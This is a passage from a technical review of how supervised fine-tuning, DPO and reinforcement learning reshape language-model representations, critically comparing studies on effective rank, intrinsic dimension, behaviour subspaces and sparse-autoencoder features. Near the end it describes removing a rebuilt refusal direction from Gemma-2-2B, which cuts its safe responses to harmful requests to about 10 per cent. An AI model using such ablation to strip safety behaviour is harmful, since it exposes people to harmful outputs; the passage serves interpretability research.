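where $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the hidden states of the trained model and the reference model. This pair's loss depends on the hidden state along one direction only. If $a$ is the preferred token on every prompt, shifting all hidden states by the same amount along $w_a - w_b$ lowers every loss, and the effective rank doesn't change.

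Now suppose half the prompts prefer $a$ and the other half $b$, and the hidden states already lie on the correct side along $w_a - w_b$. Doubling their component in that direction lowers the loss on every prompt and multiplies the variance in that direction by four. If the hidden states began with equal variance in four directions, their effective rank falls from 4 to 3.17. If they began with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and $w_a - w_b$ lies along one of the three small directions, the effective rank rises from 2.56 to 2.98. The objective is the same and the loss falls in all of these cases. Preference data with many different token contrasts might well spread variance over many directions, but that would result from the data and the starting spectrum, not from the contrastive form of the loss.

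Li and colleagues' toy model, a linear network trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss that pretraining and SFT share, leads to the same conclusion for SFT. When some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens, the effective rank first rose and then fell, even though the objective stayed the same. When they made the tokens equally common, or gave the hidden state enough dimensions, the later fall disappeared. SFT starts from a model that has already had long pretraining on data with different token frequencies, and the toy model does not show where in such a rise and fall SFT would start.

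## Do representations spread out or narrow? Spectral measurements along training runs

In theory, the same loss can raise or lower effective rank, depending on the data and the starting spectrum. Measurements of real training runs have found both. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose through SFT and DPO, but *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that it fell at each of four successive SFT stages. The two teams used the same basic formula but measured different hidden states on different texts.

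### The Tülu 3.1 sequence

Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. Its training starts with SFT on a broad mixture of instructions, continues with DPO on preference pairs and ends with RLVR. To get checkpoints during SFT and DPO, they reran both stages with the published settings.

At each checkpoint, they computed the effective rank and decay exponent of the final layer's vectors for the last token of each probe text. For the pretraining measurements, these texts were web pages from FineWeb, cut to at most 512 tokens. They probably used the same texts for the Tülu checkpoints, but they do not say so.

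Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, and then fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues show this as curves for a single model, without a table of values. The order of the stages also limits what we can infer about each objective, because DPO raised the effective rank of a model that had already been through SFT and might act differently on a base model.

They then looked for a behavioural counterpart to the fall under RLVR, using AMC-23, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Their score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $N = 512$ samples for a problem, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate is

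$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

averaged over problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the post-DPO model at $k=16$. At $k=256$ the post-DPO model was ahead.

A reversal like this can happen when training makes some problems easier and leaves the model unable to solve others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and RLVR raises the rate to 10 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With 16 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from 28 to 41 per cent. With 256 attempts, it falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

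Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps the model search for solutions. But RLVR also concentrates probability on answers that already earn reward, which could lower pass@256 even if the hidden states kept their spread. Li and colleagues give no pass@k results for the SFT and DPO stages, where effective rank rose, so we cannot tell whether expansion improves search. The result also concerns the variety of answers to mathematics problems, not performance on unfamiliar data. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) describes a similar contrast using graphs built from the steps of many sampled solutions instead of hidden states. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning was concentrated on fewer steps after reinforcement learning and spread over more after SFT.

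### The analogy with pretraining

Li and colleagues found three phases of pretraining in the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. Effective rank first drops sharply while the learning rate is still ramping up, and the model's early outputs are repetitive. Effective rank then grows two- to threefold in what they call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions and effective rank falls again. To see what the Pythia models learned in each phase, they compared the models' probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with those of a lookup model. The lookup model predicts each token from the longest matching run of preceding text in the training corpus, and 89 per cent of these matches were at most five tokens long. Agreement with the lookup model rose during the entropy-seeking phase and peaked near its end, so this phase coincided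 with memorising short phrases. Most of the gain in TriviaQA accuracy came during the compression-seeking phase, which coincided with using longer context.

Li and colleagues use this pattern to interpret the rise in rank during SFT as memorisation of the instruction data, with some loss of robustness. They are arguing by analogy, because they did not apply the memorisation measure to the Tülu checkpoints. To support this interpretation, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models from different points in pretraining, but this varies the starting model and does not isolate the effect of rising rank during SFT. They call their findings "primarily correlational".

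They also interpret compression and expansion differently at different stages of training. They associate compression with better question answering in pretraining but with narrower search in RLVR. They associate expansion with memorisation during SFT but with better search on AMC-23.

### A fall over four stages of SFT

Liu and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety refusals, in that order. Most of their runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix. After each stage, they ran the model on the same 12,000 prompts with fixed responses, balanced across general instructions, mathematics, code, safety, long reasoning and factual text.

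They computed effective rank from centred covariance eigenvalues, as Li and colleagues did, and divided it by the number of coordinates. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 coordinates, so a value of 0.74 corresponds to about 1,140 directions and 0.58 to about 890. They measured each checkpoint's "future score" by training it for a small, fixed amount on a new task and then testing it on that task.

| Checkpoint | Normalised effective rank | Target score | Future score | CKA with the base model |
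|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 | 1.00 |
| After general SFT | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 0.93 |
| After mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 0.86 |
| After code SFT | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 0.80 |
| After safety SFT | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 0.72 |
| After a general refresh | 0.64 | not given | 65.2 | 0.78 |

The future score measures how readily a model learns something new, and a model could get worse at this while still handling unfamiliar prompts well. Liu and colleagues argue that concentration predicts the loss. In the first five rows, the future score has a correlation of 0.99 with effective rank, but it correlates almost as strongly with the number of completed stages (−0.99), so these rows cannot separate the effects of narrowing and more training.

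The refresh row helps a little to separate the effect of effective rank from that of the amount of training. Liu and colleagues gave the model a short extra round of training on general instructions, and both effective rank and future score rose despite the added training. But practice on general instructions could help with a new task directly, regardless of its effect on the spectrum.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the numbers themselves. Liu and colleagues say they used three random seeds for the core runs on small models and planned to report confidence intervals, but their tables have no intervals. They describe a regression of future score on the geometric measures but do not give its coefficients. Their table of robustness checks lists an "expected interpretation" for each check instead of a result, and they give no figures for the full fine-tuning run meant to rule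 out an effect of LoRA. They mention a package of scripts and configuration files but do not link to it.

They also say that the target score improves monotonically, but it dips from 67.5 to 66.9 after code SFT. The dip means little, because they measure target performance on the domain just trained, so each row is a score on a different task. Until someone reproduces the experiment, the fall from 0.74 to 0.58 is weak evidence against the Tülu result.

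Their theoretical argument for the link with future learning has a gap too. They suppose that successive stages reuse the same few update directions and so add variance along them, which lowers the participation ratio. A future task that depends on some other direction $v$ would then need a number of examples proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$. But adding variance along other directions reduces only $v$'s share of the total variance, not $\sigma_v^2$ itself. If representations vary along only two directions, $v$ and one other, each with variance 1, raising the other variance to 9 cuts the participation ratio from 2 to 1.22 but leaves $\sigma_v^2$ at 1, so the number of examples given by the formula stays the same. The argument might still work if the model rescales its hidden states to a fixed length, because growth in one direction would then shrink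 the others, but Liu and colleagues do not include this step.

They tried four remedies:

- **Replay** mixes 5, 10 or 20 per cent of general or earlier data into each stage, with the total number of tokens held fixed.
- **Feature refresh** is the short general stage in the last row of the table.
- **Diversity regularisation** adds a penalty on the average squared cosine between pairs of centred hidden states in a batch. For unit-length vectors with mean zero, this average is one over the participation ratio, so the penalty pushes directly for more even variance.
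- **Update decorrelation** penalises overlap between the leading directions of the current LoRA update and those of earlier stages. Without the penalty, the overlap rose from 0.24 to 0.51 over the four stages.

Liu and colleagues plot a trade-off between target performance and these measures of concentration, but their tables give exact values for only one remedy, the refresh. They note that each remedy may have other effects. Replay may dilute learning of the target task, and decorrelation may help simply by giving the adapter more usable capacity.

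### Differences that could reverse the sign

| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters for the stage table |
| Hidden states | last token, final layer | all probe tokens, across layers |
| Probe text | web pages, probably | prompts and responses from six domains |
| Weights trained | all | mostly low-rank adapters |
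| Training data | broad SFT mixture, then preference pairs | general, mathematics, code and safety SFT |

Model size alone probably does not explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also report a composite collapse index that averages rank loss with several other measures. After safety tuning, the index was 0.50 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so the larger model showed a weaker effect but no reversal. The narrowness of the later stages does not fully explain the disagreement either, because effective rank had already fallen from 0.74 to 0.71 after general SFT, the stage most like Tülu's.

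LoRA could have contributed to the fall in effective rank, because each adapter changes a weight matrix along only a few directions. But a low-rank update does not necessarily lower the effective rank of the representations. Effective rank falls if the update amplifies directions that already hold most of the variance, and rises if it adds variance in weak directions. Only a full fine-tuning run on the same data could show whether LoRA caused the fall.

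The choice of tokens is a more likely cause. In a 500-token text, the last token supplies only one of the 500 vectors, so the effective rank of last-token vectors could double with little effect on a figure pooled over all tokens. The pooled figure also depends on differences between groups, such as prompts and responses, or code and refusals. If safety training makes refusals more alike, it can reduce the pooled spread without narrowing the vectors the model uses to predict the next word of a web page. Liu and colleagues report that safety tuning concentrates the representations of late response tokens in particular.

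Results can also differ between layers. Liu and colleagues found the strongest concentration in the middle and late layers, but their table gives a single effective-rank figure without identifying the layer or average of layers it describes. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in intermediate layers during pretraining, but they do not report checking those layers for SFT and DPO.

### Intrinsic dimension and the choice of text

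The best evidence that the probe text can reverse the sign comes from a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions a point can move in while staying within the cloud. The TwoNN estimator uses each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the vectors fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly at that scale, then

$$P(r_2/r_1 > m) = m^{-d}.$$

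The median ratio is therefore $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Intrinsic dimension can differ greatly from effective rank. A curve that winds through fifty perpendicular directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its effective rank can be close to 50.

*Less is More* (2025) compares intrinsic dimension on the fine-tuning corpus and on other text. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model that predicts masked words, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of task-oriented dialogues. They estimated the dimension around each of 60,000 token vectors from its 128 nearest neighbours. On held-out MultiWOZ dialogues, the average dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, it changed by 0.1 or less.

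In another case, after fine-tuning on Wikipedia, GPT-2-medium had a lower intrinsic dimension on held-out Wikipedia text but a higher one on Reddit comments and MultiWOZ dialogues. The same model would therefore look narrower or wider depending on the text used to measure it.

The same thing could explain the disagreement over effective rank. Liu and colleagues' probe texts come partly from the model's training domains and have a format similar to the training data. Li and colleagues probably measured web pages, which differ from Tülu's instruction data. But the RoBERTa and GPT-2 models are small, and the researchers trained them to predict ordinary text, without the prompt-and-response format of SFT. One could test the explanation by running both sets of probe texts through the same Tülu checkpoints and computing effective rank in the same way. Liu and colleagues plot results for several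 kinds of probe text but give no values for these comparisons.

Intrinsic dimension can rise during fine-tuning, even on text from the fine-tuning task. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B with LoRA on eight tasks, using 1,000 training examples for each. After every epoch, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors at each layer. It generally rose over 15 epochs, sometimes after an early dip, on both the training and validation prompts. The changes were larger in the later layers.

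The length of training appears to matter. Janapati and Ji found that models tended to overfit after about four epochs, and in separate runs that stopped at four, intrinsic dimension stayed close to that of the original model. *Less is More* describes a similar change in a BERT model trained to recognise emotions in dialogue, whose intrinsic dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch and then climbed to about 8, while its validation loss rose strongly. An early fit to the task followed by memorisation would produce this pattern. That explanation would agree with Li and colleagues' reading of expansion as memorisation, but they measured effective rank, which rose throughout SFT without an early dip.

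Neither spreading out nor narrowing consistently means better performance. Janapati and Ji sometimes saw large gains in validation accuracy while intrinsic dimension fell. They also compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the weights do not change. Prompts with five or more examples gave higher intrinsic dimensions than fine-tuning but lower accuracy. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the average accuracy across four models was 58.5 per cent with ten examples in the prompt and 76.1 per cent after fine-tuning.

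Janapati and Ji say this conflicts with *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), which they say usually found higher intrinsic dimension after SFT than with few-shot prompts. Doimo and colleagues used a different estimator on the last prompt token, in Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The early layers behaved similarly regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. In the last layers, intrinsic dimension was lower where the clusters of hidden states matched the answer letters more closely. Doimo and colleagues suggest that a model needs fewer features once it starts to encode which letter it will give. Averaging over all layers could hide this drop in the last layers.

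Different measures can also give opposite results for the same model and text. *GeoMathCode* (2026), a study of models that solve geometry problems by alternating mathematics and code, found that SFT raised the effective rank of reasoning representations and lowered their intrinsic dimension. The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes richer in information but follows more regular paths. Both changes can occur together because vectors can lie on a surface that has fewer dimensions but bends through more directions. A fall in intrinsic dimension therefore does not contradict the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found.

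### DPO, shared shifts and random preferences

The findings for DPO also appear to conflict, but in a different way. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rises, while Liu and colleagues say that preference optimisation amplifies anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. *ECHO* (2026) suggests how both could be true. It found that preference optimisation added a shared offset to the hidden states, in the same direction across prompts, token positions, and both preferred and rejected responses. Such a shift in the mean can raise the average cosine similarity without changing the centred effective rank.

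The offset can also damage generation. It acts on the output layer and favours one token, which can dominate the model's text as the offset grows. This happened in 14 of the 17 families of base models in the *ECHO* experiments under a loss that ranks responses token by token. Ordinary DPO runs also showed the offset, but no single token dominated the text.

A measured change also needs a baseline, because training on meaningless data may produce a similar change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) tests this for weights. It compares two ordinary DPO runs on a Qwen model, using 10,000 preference pairs, with a run in which the preferred and rejected responses were swapped in a random half of the pairs. The ordinary runs ranked 65 and 74 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, and the swapped run 51 per cent. Yet the normalised stable rank of the weight update,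 a measure of how many directions it uses, was 0.053 and 0.054 in the ordinary runs and 0.055 in the swapped one. A similar control for hidden states would show how much of the rise during DPO depends on learning the preferences.

The weights may also keep almost the same spectrum while the spectrum of the hidden states changes. *GRRR* (2026) compares the weight matrices of 29 pairs of checkpoints, such as a base model and the same model after SFT or reinforcement learning. The singular values barely changed. The hidden states can still change, because the spread of a layer's outputs depends on how its weights line up with its inputs. Suppose a matrix doubles one direction and halves another, and the inputs have variances of 4 and 1. If the matrix doubles the direction with more variance, the outputs have variances of 16 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.08. If it doubles the other direction,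 the variances are 1 and 4 and the effective rank is 1.65, although the singular values are the same.

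## Which directions and features each objective changes

Effective rank does not change under rotation, so two training methods could raise it by the same amount even if one leaves the model's directions almost unchanged and the other replaces many of them. Researchers distinguish these cases by tracking particular directions or features between checkpoints.

### Finding the subspace for a behaviour

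In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for two unwanted behaviours: repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop of text, and sycophancy, where it goes along with a belief the user has stated. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied negative learning.)

They treat the probability $p$ of a behaviour as depending on a few directions in the model's internal state $\phi$. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, then

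$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta^\top z + \tau, \qquad z = U^\top \phi.$$

Training could make a model less sycophantic by moving the subspace $U$, moving the model's states within $U$, or weakening the effect of those states on the output ($\beta$ and $\tau$). Wang and colleagues call the first change "rewriting" and the other two "reweighting".

To find $U$, they begin with the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They collect texts with and without the behaviour and average each neuron's activation over the relevant tokens. A text counts as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence occurs three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, after at least 50 tokens of ordinary text. A second version of the method uses each neuron's contribution to its layer's output instead of its activation:

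$$c_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation, $w_j$ the vector that the neuron adds, and $o$ the output of the whole block.

Next they train a classifier to detect the behaviour from these numbers, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. They keep the neurons with positive weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves 26 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy, out of several hundred thousand. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the chosen neurons vary most, and $U$ consists of the fewest top directions needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance.

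A subspace that predicts a behaviour may have no influence on it, so Wang and colleagues also intervened. While a model generated text, they strengthened or weakened the part of its state that lay in the subspace:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, UU^\top (x - \mu),$$

with $x$ the activations of the chosen neurons and $\mu$ their mean. Strengthening it increased repetition in all 23 models they tested, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, although at high strengths the effect sometimes levelled off or reversed. The repetition subspace therefore does influence repetition in these models. The intervention does not test whether rotating the subspace during training would change the behaviour.

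### Overlap with the base model

The training runs used only Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained the model to show either more or less of a behaviour, using SFT, DPO from the base model, or DPO after SFT. Starting DPO from the base model separates the effect of the objective from the effect of training order, which are confounded in the Tülu measurements. At each checkpoint, the subspace was refitted and its projector overlap with the base model's subspace was computed.

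In the table, the behaviour score for repetition is the rate of repeated three-character sequences. For sycophancy it is the model's preference for the sycophantic answer.

| Training target | Overlap: SFT | Overlap: DPO | Overlap: SFT, then DPO | Score: SFT | Score: DPO | Score: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 | 0.723 | 0.403 | 0.942 |
| Less repetition | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.565 |
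| More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.474 | 0.666 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.695 | 0.330 | 0.436 | 0.297 |

After DPO from the base model, the average overlap with the base model's subspace was 0.939, with a mean principal angle of 7.64 degrees. After SFT, the average overlap was 0.745, with a mean angle of 25.07 degrees. DPO after SFT had an average overlap of 0.654 and ended further from the base model than SFT alone in all four cases. During DPO from the base model, the overlap stayed high at the intermediate checkpoints, so the subspace did not move far and then return.

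Much of the base model's representation was still usable after SFT, even though the leading directions had turned by about 25 degrees on average. Wang and colleagues measured how well the base model's subspace still separated texts with the behaviour from texts without it, using the squared distance between the two groups' means relative to the variation within the groups. After SFT, the old subspace kept between 81 and 97 per cent of the separation that the newly fitted subspace gave.

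Output probabilities sometimes changed far more than the subspace did. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a high value means that the model assigns the text a low probability. After SFT towards sycophancy, the model's perplexity on truthful answers was 11.7. Further training with DPO, also towards sycophancy, raised it to 1,485, while the overlap with the base subspace fell only from 0.773 to 0.721. This fits the theory of DPO, in which the loss can lower the probability of rejected responses without requiring any particular change in the hidden states.

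### Update size and measurement noise

Wang and colleagues used the same base checkpoint, behaviour, data construction and evaluation examples for SFT and DPO. The behaviour scores suggest that the two methods still changed the model by different amounts. For sycophancy, the scores of the two SFT runs, trained in opposite directions, differ by 0.316, while those of the two DPO runs from the base model differ by only 0.038. For repetition, the DPO run meant to increase it scored lower than the one meant to reduce it.

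So DPO may have preserved the subspace mainly because it barely changed the model. However, the two DPO runs also differ in the expected direction on another measure of repetition, the probability that the model gives to repetitive text. The difference is 0.033, not much less than the 0.048 for SFT, which counts against this explanation. But the sycophancy runs show a large gap by both measures. A fairer comparison would use SFT and DPO checkpoints that had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

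The sycophancy runs also suggest that part of DPO's small rotation is noise. The run towards more sycophancy and the run towards less both had an overlap of 0.9498 at step 6, and these overlaps fell only to 0.938 and 0.939 by step 60. Most of the measured change was therefore present by step 6 and did not depend on which answers the training preferred. Fitting the base model's subspace twice, on different examples, would show how much overlap is lost without any training.

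At least one of the paper's repetition figures must be wrong. The paper also gives the squared projection distance between two $r$-dimensional subspaces, which equals $r$ times one minus their overlap. The reported distances and overlaps therefore imply that the repetition subspaces had between 22 and 25 dimensions. But the paper reports that 26 distinct neurons were selected across all repetition checkpoints. Two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must share at least 22 dimensions, so their overlap would be at least 0.917, and the reported 0.693 for SFT would be impossible.

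The two DPO values for repetition, 0.960 and 0.920, equal 24/25 and 23/25. Together with the mean angles of 3.59 and 7.20 degrees, they match a case in which one or two of 25 directions turn by 90 degrees and the others do not move. Gradual rotation would be unlikely to give such round numbers, but a change in which neurons the classifier selects could. If two neurons always fire together, the classifier may pick one before training and the other afterwards, which turns the subspace even though the model still represents repetition in the same way.

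The sycophancy figures are at least consistent with one another. Those subspaces had 28 or 29 dimensions among 92 neurons, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 0.3. In the base model, covering 90 per cent of the variance took 8 dimensions for activations and 29 for contributions, so the comparison probably used contributions. Contributions depend on the output weights as well as the activations, so a change in overlap may not come entirely from the representations. Wang and colleagues say that the contrast between SFT and DPO holds for both activations and contributions.

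They are more cautious about what DPO does instead of moving the subspace, because their estimates of how states move within the subspace, and of how strongly the subspace affects the output, varied with the behaviour and the estimation method. "Reweighting" is therefore mostly a name for the behavioural change that rotation does not explain. They also did not test the models on unrelated tasks in this comparison, so they did not measure whether the rotation harms performance out of distribution.

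### Features that belong to one model

An analysis that starts from a behaviour finds only the neurons linked to it. A sparse autoencoder gives a broader view. This small network approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Python code. But autoencoders trained separately on a base model and its fine-tuned version may learn different dictionaries, which makes their features hard to match.

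A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models. For a token on which the base model has hidden state $a^{(O)}$ and the tuned model $a^{(T)}$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{(O)}_{\text{enc}}a^{(O)} + W^{(T)}_{\text{enc}}a^{(T)} + b\big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)} = W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}} f + b^{(i)}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The two models share the feature strengths $f$, but each has its own decoder, the matrix that turns features back into a hidden state. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once.

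Since $f$ is shared, the decoders contain the differences between the models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, score feature $k$ by the relative size of its two decoder vectors:

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W^{(T)}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}{\lVert W^{(O)}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1 + \lVert W^{(T)}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}.$$

A score near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A score near 1 means only the tuned model uses it, and a score near 0 means only the base model does.

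Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once by SFT and once by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Most features scored around 0.5 in every case. After SFT, a substantial number scored above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and others scored close to 0. After reinforcement learning, very few scored near either end. They conclude that SFT creates many features and discards many others, while reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's features. They saw the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and when they trained one crosscoder on the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models together.

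Some of the features that SFT seems to have created could be old ones that it amplified, because amplification also raises the score. Suppose SFT makes an existing feature four times as strong wherever it occurs. The crosscoder uses the same value of $f$ for both models, so the tuned model's decoder vector has to be four times as long as the base model's, and the score is $4/(1+4) = 0.8$. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, which also uses crosscoders, concludes that SFT for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses features of the base model, rather than creating new abilities.

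Besides their loss functions, the SFT and reinforcement-learning runs differed in learning rate and training text. SFT used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, 50 times that of reinforcement learning. Both used the same problems, but SFT trained on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Half of the 400 million tokens used to train the crosscoders were reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1. These traces probably resemble the SFT targets more than they resemble the reinforcement-learning model's own answers, which could make changes due to SFT easier to detect. The crosscoders covered only the middle layer of each model.

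The result about timing is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 highest-scoring features at five points in training. The SFT lists had many features in common, while neighbouring reinforcement-learning lists had almost none until late in training. They take this to mean that SFT settles on its features early and reinforcement learning keeps exploring. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that the same feature number may refer to different features in separately trained crosscoders. Even if features were matched perfectly, slight noise could reshuffle the top 50 if nearly every reinforcement-learning feature scores close to 0.5.

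The models did differ out of distribution. SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH500 from 40.0 to 69.2 per cent but cut its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning brought the two scores to 71.4 and 76.1 per cent. To find the features responsible, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. On such questions across five tasks, they found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model. Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the questions. Raising them in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 per cent of the errors.

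Selecting the questions this way may exaggerate the effects. The base model starts with every answer wrong and the tuned model with every answer right, so disturbing them can only raise the base model's score or lower the tuned model's. Raising the features corrected 23 to 24 per cent of errors on LogiQA and 28 to 33 per cent on PIQA, two tasks not used to choose the features. Random guessing would correct about 25 per cent on LogiQA, which has four answer options, and 50 per cent on PIQA, which has two. A comparison with randomly chosen features would show whether these particular ones matter.

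None of this is direct evidence about DPO, because the reinforcement learning here was a form of RLVR. The agreement with Wang and colleagues' results is suggestive, but SFT may also have made the larger overall update in both studies.

### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using ordinary web text, then applied them to those models' chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and used 100 of them per token. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose by about 5 per cent when the text changed from web to chat, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the model changed from base to chat.

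The two versions of a model might simply have very similar hidden states, so Galichin and colleagues ran both on the same web text and kept only the tokens for which the cosine between their hidden states was below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of the total, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the error in reconstructing the chat model's hidden state was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' hidden states. But the active features had changed. Features active in both models made up 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either, which means that about 18 to 67 of each model's 100 active features were shared.

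Their case study was refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average hidden state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild that direction from the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests, choosing the features once with the chat model and once with the base model. Only 5 features appeared in both sets. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's set reduced the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent when the direction was rebuilt from the base model's set.

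This is good evidence that fine-tuning used existing features for refusal, though they do not account for all of the refusal direction. The direction rebuilt from the 64 features had a cosine of 0.51 with the real one, so it captured only about a quarter of the real direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Some of the rest could be new.

The method is also biased towards finding that features are old, because an autoencoder trained only on the base model can describe everything only in terms of the base model's features. A crosscoder can assign a feature to one model alone, so it can find features that look new. The disagreement between Shi and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues may therefore come as much from the choice of dictionary as from the training. The chat models had been through several stages of training, including SFT and preference training, so we cannot tell which objective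 caused the drift.

Features can change a great deal while hidden states look similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that raw activations stayed highly aligned even after substantial SFT, but it could still rank individual features by how often they flipped. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 differ by 45 per cent of that length, which is large enough for different features to become active.

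### Where in the text the changes occur

SFT and DPO looked much more alike in an experiment on refusing irrelevant requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (*Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, 2024) trained models to perform chosen tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." SFT used the correct response as its target. DPO used the same response as the preferred one, and the rejected response was a refusal when the model should answer or an answer when it should refuse.

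In Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT and DPO both changed mainly the representations of the last few prompt tokens, as measured by the cosine distance between each token's representation before and after training at every layer. On kinds of request absent from training, the changes were small and confined to the deeper layers. Circuit Breakers, a method whose loss explicitly pushes the representations of unwanted requests to right angles with their original positions, changed representations throughout the prompt. SFT and DPO act only on the probability of the response, and the model can learn to refuse by altering the last tokens before the response begins, so there is little pressure to change the rest.

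In this case Yunis and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of steps separately for each method, and both methods learned the behaviour. For example, when mathematics and programming were the permitted tasks, the SFT model refused 99 per cent of requests of the kinds it had learned to refuse, and the DPO model refused all of them. On new kinds of irrelevant request, the SFT model refused 52 per cent and the DPO model 78 per cent. A weak DPO run is therefore a less likely explanation for why the changes occur in similar places. The two methods could still differ in the direction of their changes, altering the same tokens while rotating quite different subspaces.

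Cosine distance can also miss changes in earlier tokens, because a language model's hidden states usually share a large common component. Suppose this component has length 10 and the part that depends on the text has length 1. If training rotates the text-specific part by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new vectors is $100/101$, so the distance is only about 0.01. The refusal task is also unusually simple, since the model has to make one decision at the end of the prompt and then give a fixed reply.

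*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked how far SFT moved the representations of entities held out from training, and how much their positions relative to one another changed. Both measures rose, so SFT rearranged the representations rather than just shifting them all by the same amount. Both rose less under self-distillation, which uses the model's own predictions as a training signal.

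### Whether SFT and DPO belong together

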